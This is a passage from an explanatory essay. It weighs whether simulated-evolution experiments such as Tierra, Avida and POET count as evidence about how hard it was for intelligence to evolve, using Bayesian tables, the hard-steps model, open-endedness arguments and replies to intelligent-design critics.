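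| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 10,000 times the training of GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^16 | about twice the agents' networks in one ocean run |

Experiments on small problems have measured savings of about twentyfold with NEAT and perhaps a thousandfold with AlphaEvolve, which drew on human knowledge. Multiplying such savings together could overstate the total, because two improvements may remove the same waste.

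How much computation an engineer could save also depends on how hard nature's search was. In the example with on/off switches, rewarding each correct switch reduced the average number of tries by nearly 10 orders of magnitude for 40 switches and by about 27 orders of magnitude for 100. An engineer could save that much only if nature's search had no reward for partial progress. If each small improvement in the brain already helped animals survive, nature already had most of this advantage, and a better series of tests would save much less.

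An engineered search may even be less efficient than nature, since a sensible-looking order of tests can hinder it, as in Cicala and colleagues' experiment. Shulman and Bostrom also mention Eric Baum's argument that evolution organised the genome so that later improvements were easier to find. Much of this happened before the first neurons, so Cotra's 10^41 FLOP does not include it. A simulation that started without a similarly organised genome would have to evolve one, or its designers would have to supply it.

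## What the record says about how hard intelligence was to evolve

The largest simulated worlds have used at least 20 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra attributes to nature, so their failure to produce intelligence is unsurprising and only weak evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve. We can calculate how weak with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability someone gave each hypothesis beforehand by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

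### Weighing the failures

Suppose there are three hypotheses about how general intelligence like that of humans evolves:

- It evolves readily even in small worlds, no larger than those researchers have already run.
- It needs roughly Earth's resources, meaning as many animals, as much time and as varied a planet, but usually evolves where these are available.
- It needs luck across many planets, because most planets with Earth's resources never produce it.

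Someone who doubts the first hypothesis, that intelligence evolves readily in small worlds, and considers the other two equally likely might start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Seventy years of failure would be unlikely under the first hypothesis, with a probability of, say, 0.05, and practically certain under the other two.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the failures | Product | Probability after |
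|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small worlds are enough | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Earth's resources | 0.45 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.497 |
| Luck across many planets | 0.45 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.497 |

The failures nearly rule out the first hypothesis. Its probability shifts to the other two, but the odds between them stay as even as before. The second hypothesis corresponds to the scale reading and the third to the hard-route reading. The missing-ingredient reading is compatible with all three, since a simulation that lacks a necessary mechanism would fail no matter how easily intelligence evolves elsewhere.

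Other assumptions give these results:

| Change to the assumptions | Small worlds | Earth's resources | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.884 | 0.110 |
| An even chance that every simulation lacked a necessary mechanism | 0.055 | 0.472 | 0.472 |
| A one in five chance that shortcuts would have made up for the lack of Earth's resources | 0.006 | 0.442 | 0.552 |

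Only the last change makes the failures evidence for luck and against Earth's resources, and one in five is a generous probability for a shortcut that would have had to save 20 orders of magnitude. A much larger experiment could provide stronger evidence. If a simulated world with Earth's resources had a 90% chance of succeeding under the second hypothesis and still failed, the probability of luck would rise to about 0.91.

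The figure of 0.05 is probably too low. A brain would not have helped Tierra's programs, and the foragers on Bejjani and colleagues' beach had no memory. Worlds whose inhabitants could learn or remember, such as PolyWorld and JaxLife, held at most a few hundred of them. Even if a small but well-designed world could produce intelligence, these experiments might easily have failed to do so. The third row of the table allows for this by assuming a 0.5 probability that a necessary mechanism was missing, which would make failure certain. The probability of failure on the first hypothesis then becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the hypothesis loses only about half its starting probability.

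Repeated failures add little evidence when the runs share the same limitations. If 58 independent runs each had a 5 percent chance of success, they would all fail only about 5 percent of the time. But a thousand runs of Tierra would all have the same uniform memory and nothing to think about, so together they would provide little more evidence than one.

Intelligence might also take a million times more computation than any simulation has used so far, but still only a tiny fraction of what evolution on Earth used. The simulations would have been just as certain to fail in that case, so their failures are not evidence against this possibility.

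### What the early plateaus add

All three readings predict no intelligence so far, but they differ on where and why a run should stop. Suppose a researcher makes a world ten times larger, changes nothing else, and it stalls at the same point. If that result has a probability of 0.2 under the scale reading and 0.8 under the missing-ingredient reading, the odds of a missing ingredient relative to insufficient scale rise fourfold. The result doesn't test the hard-route reading, because a run that stalls among simple copiers has not reached the part of the route that might be hard.

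The results slightly favor the view that simulated evolution is missing an ingredient. Cicala and colleagues gained little from using 32 times as many programs on one polynomial, whereas new kinds of terrain allowed POET to keep making progress. Bejjani and colleagues found that foraging evolved more reliably in larger worlds, but on their typical beach little changed after it evolved.

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) tested one mechanism, coevolution with parasites, more directly in Avida. The researchers removed the larger rewards for harder logic operations. A program could survive by performing any one of the nine operations, and the starting programs performed only NOT. They also added parasites to half the populations. A parasite could infect any host that shared at least one operation with it, and it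 took 80 percent of the host's processor time. EQU, the hardest operation, evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without.

A host could escape its parasites by switching to another operation. But each parasite came to perform four or five operations and could still infect hosts from earlier times, so hosts did not just alternate between two easy operations. Increasingly, the safe operations were ones not yet used, and these were mostly harder.

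Zaman and colleagues then tested which parts of this process made the hosts more complex. In one set of runs, they froze the mixture of parasites as it stood halfway through an earlier run, so the hosts faced a varied but unchanging environment. In another, they replayed the recorded changes in the parasite population, so the environment changed but did not respond to the hosts. In both, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but clearly less complex than when the parasites could evolve in response to them.

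This is good evidence that a mechanism can carry evolution further without a larger world, but not that it removes the limit, since Avida had only nine operations and EQU was the last of them. Tierra also had parasites, and it stalled. Its hosts had no equivalent of Avida's other eight operations to switch to in order to escape the parasites.

### Comparing simulations with Earth

Earth's history is difficult to use as evidence because of an observation selection effect. People could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, whether the odds were one in two or one in 10^1000. Simulations don't have this bias because the researcher exists whether or not the run succeeds. Researchers are more likely to publish runs with interesting results, but that bias would make simulated evolution look more successful than it is.

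People can still learn something from Earth, although philosophers disagree about how much they learn from their own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, anyone who exists should favour hypotheses on which there are more observers like them. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that this makes their Non-hard Intelligence hypothesis 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, before considering any evidence from fossils or simulations. Under the rival Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of the observers who actually exist, and their existence alone favours neither hypothesis. A starting probability of 0.45 for luck therefore makes sense only to someone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption or means fairly moderate luck.

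Other animals are more useful evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever, on branches that split from the human one much later. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not that they will find it in separate lineages such as the octopus's. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving brains like these from simple nervous systems was probably not exceedingly hard.

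PolyWorld, JaxLife and the worlds built by Bejjani and colleagues all gave their agents neural networks at the start, but nothing as intelligent as an octopus evolved in any of them. Evolution on Earth got from simple nervous systems to that level of intelligence several times, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the simulations' failure. A better one is that their worlds were too small or were missing some mechanism.

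However, all these animals may have inherited the same lucky advantage. The eyes of humans, octopuses and fruit flies differ greatly, but they all use proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor, a worm, already had. Some obscure feature of that worm's genes or neurons could have been just as important for brains, and simulated neurons might lack it. The comparison also doesn't cover human intelligence, which no other lineage has reached.

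Luck could also have come earlier, or in the last stretch. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that humans appeared suspiciously late in the time available, as we would expect if their evolution depended on one or more "hard steps", each of which typically takes longer than a planet stays habitable. We cannot tell how hard such steps were from their dates. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the few people who finish, the three hardest locks take about the same time, because anyone who needed longer ran out of time, and the same would be true of a lock that normally took a million years.

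However, the method can put an upper bound on the number of hard steps. Earth had about a billion habitable years left when humans appeared, so there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, with at most one in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The five candidates that earlier writers most often proposed are the origins of life, of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which could mean either that it took luck or that every other lineage in which it happened died out. Mills and colleagues suggest that the long delays occurred because Earth's surface was at first unfit for some of these steps, and that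 each became possible only when geology and earlier life had changed the conditions. They present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

If a step came soon after conditions allowed it, that would favour the hypothesis that Earth's resources are enough, while a long unexplained wait would favour luck. Simulations can add little evidence on this, because those whose creatures have brains start after four of the five candidate steps, and only those that start from random code test anything like the first.

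### A missing idea

Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, think the field is missing an idea about how to make evolution keep inventing. Evolution on Earth has done so for billions of years in what amounts to a single run, whereas even the most creative algorithms stop producing anything interesting within days. Biologists can use selection, competition and adaptation to analyse what happened in nature, but programmers haven't been able to use these concepts to write a process that does the same. Stanley and his colleagues suspect that such a process could be much simpler to describe than a brain, in which case it would be a mistake to wait for bigger computers.

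As an example of what the answer might involve, they give four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014:

1. Individuals must meet some minimum requirement before they can reproduce, and it must not be trivial.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the requirement.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. There must be no limit in principle to how large and complex individuals can become.

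Tierra came close to meeting all four conditions. A program had to copy itself, each new kind of host gave parasites another way to reproduce, a program's own code determined whose instructions it ran, and memory was the main limit on its length. Tierra still stalled. Soros and Stanley proposed the conditions as necessary and never said they were sufficient, so this doesn't refute them, but it means that the missing idea has yet to be found.

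A later algorithm by Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolves mazes together with robots that solve them, so changes in each population keep creating new problems for the other. Stanley and colleagues imagine running it for a billion years with enough computing power and finding mazes the size of the solar system, and robots that can solve them. They are unsure whether this would be open-ended in the most ambitious sense. The robots would hardly have general intelligence, since they would have encountered only mazes. The example is also weak support for the argument that scale is not the problem, since it assumes a billion years of computation.

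Others blame the fitness function. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) argues that externally defined objectives prevent evolutionary computation from being as open-ended as nature, and *Genesis* (2026) removes the fitness function to find out which parts of a system keep evolution going without it. But removing the fitness function cannot be enough, because Tierra never had one and still did not become open-ended.

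The experiments with parasites and with POET's terrain are the best support for the view that simulated evolution is missing an idea, since in both a new mechanism took evolution further. Lenski's bacteria are evidence against it, because they have kept adapting for decades in plain flasks by ordinary mutation and selection. The view is also hard to disprove, because whenever a researcher adds an ingredient and the run still stalls, somebody can say that another one must be missing. It would be more convincing if its supporters named the ingredient beforehand, and a small world with it then kept evolving longer than much larger worlds without it.

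### Too little world

Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that mutation and selection worked very well, and kept producing clever strategies until the simulated worlds were too simple to reward new ones. Artificial life had "evolution, but not enough world". Part of what it lacked was inside the organisms. The smallest synthetic cell biologists had built contained 473 genes, including 149 whose functions were unknown when it was made, while an Avida program starts with 50 instructions, most of which do nothing.

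Bejjani and colleagues note that AI models gained new kinds of abilities as they grew, and suggest that ecosystems might do the same. The gap between simulations and nature is so large that nobody can rule this out. But as language models grew, they also trained on more text, which contained new things to learn, whereas enlarging a simulated world only adds more of the same environment.

The main difficulty with blaming scale is that there is much better evidence for making simulated worlds richer than for making them bigger, and making them richer means adding new kinds of object, new senses and new ways for organisms to affect each other. Believers in a missing ingredient recommend the same thing, so the two sides would disagree only about how many additions are necessary and whether one matters more than the rest.

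Supporters of the scale reading could also blame nearly any failure on the simulated world's size until someone ran a world as large as Earth, which may never happen. A fairer test would be to enlarge one world in stages without changing its contents.

### The argument from design

Supporters of intelligent design, who hold that some features of living things must come from an intelligent cause, draw a different lesson from Avida. Mind Matters' *Can computers simply evolve greater intelligence?* argues that by rewarding the steps towards EQU, the experimenters moved the need for design from the organism to the environment. They had also written the code that the first program used to copy itself. A later version of Avida evolved simple learning, but only where the environment contained patterns worth learning, and Mind Matters sees this as another case of design moved into the environment.

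People chose Avida's rewards, but the rewards did not require a particular solution. The Panda's Thumb's *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), a reply to the intelligent-design author Winston Ewert, notes that the 23 successful populations performed EQU in 23 different ways, none of which matched the 19-instruction program people had written. In one of them, EQU depended on 35 instructions. The chance of drawing those 35 at random is about one in 3 × 10^49, but that number does not measure how hard EQU was to evolve, because the instructions did not have to appear all at once.

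Later experiments weaken the criticism further. Zaman and colleagues gave no extra reward for harder operations, and evolved parasites created the pressure towards EQU. Hand-written copying code is not essential either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw replicators arise from random programs. In Cicala and colleagues' system, which leaves all copying to the programs, replication and problem-solving emerged together. People still chose the programming languages and the tasks.

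Nature also contains patterns worth learning, such as the smell of food or the order of the seasons, and no experimenter put them there. A critic can always say that somebody designed whatever is left in a simulation. But if the critic also says that someone designed the laws of nature to produce such patterns, the dispute is no longer about what evolution can do, and no simulation could settle it.

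Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020) offers two mathematical arguments. The programmer Jonathan Bartlett appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern. If every setting of a row of switches had a random score, finding a good setting would not help evolution find a better one nearby, and it would do no better than guessing. Evolution does far better when each correct switch brings a small advantage. The theorems therefore show that evolution needs a world with some order, but not that it needs a designer.

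The other argument comes from Eric Holloway, who says that algorithms cannot produce endless novelty and cites a proof he wrote with Robert Marks. Judging by its title, the proof is about whether anyone can know that a program's novelty is unbounded, not whether it is. Holloway also compares evolution to a word game in which CAT can become DOG through COT and COG, but no such path leads from TRANSMUTATION to PERAMBULATION. This is a fair picture of a hard landscape, but if anything it supports the hard-route reading, which requires luck rather than design.

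Nelson and Sanford's *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* found that no new logic operations evolved in Avida when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5 percent or less. In the EQU experiment, by contrast, even the easiest operation doubled a program's processor time. If useful mutations in nature mostly have small effects, Avida may make complex features look easier to evolve than they are.

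But population size also matters most when advantages are small. By a standard approximation, a single new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of taking over a population, or 15 percent when *s* is 0.075. It usually dies out by accident, so the same ability has to evolve several times before it spreads. A few thousand programs, as in the EQU experiment, get far fewer opportunities for this than the several hundred million bacteria in one of Lenski's flasks. The result fits the scale explanation at least as well as it fits the critics' view.

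The Bayesian table could include a fourth hypothesis, that unguided evolution cannot produce intelligence at all. Simulated evolution was certain to fail under this hypothesis, but also under the hypotheses of Earth's resources and luck, so its failures don't favor the fourth hypothesis over those two.

### Intelligence learned from human data

Stanley and colleagues suggested in 2017 that open-endedness might be a prerequisite for human-like AI. Engineers have since reached general AI without first writing an open-ended algorithm. Hughes and colleagues attributed its rise mainly to training on internet-scale data, and in 2024 they still described AI that keeps improving itself without end as elusive. One could argue that the open-endedness came from the data, since human culture has been producing new ideas for thousands of years and the models learned from its records.

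These models now do more than imitate their training text. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it a day later.

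Results like this suggest that building intelligent machines was not extremely difficult for engineers, but they are much weaker evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The first animals with brains had no human writing to learn from, and an animal's early death does not indicate which genes in its lineage should change.

The success is still slightly relevant to evolution. Part of Non-hard Intelligence is the idea that there are many simple designs for an intelligent system, which should make it easier for engineers to find one. Suppose their success had a probability of 0.8 if Earth's resources are usually enough, and 0.6 if intelligence needs luck. Even odds between the two hypotheses would then become four to three in favor of the first. Somebody who thinks the success was due almost entirely to human data would assign nearly equal probabilities, and the odds would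 hardly move. AdA is better evidence in this respect, because it learned to solve unfamiliar problems without human text, though only within XLand.

Even an AI that had learned everything for itself would not be evidence of how likely the early steps of evolution were. If the origin of life or of complex cells was the improbable step, most planets would never evolve a nervous system, but engineers could still build an AI because they can skip both steps.
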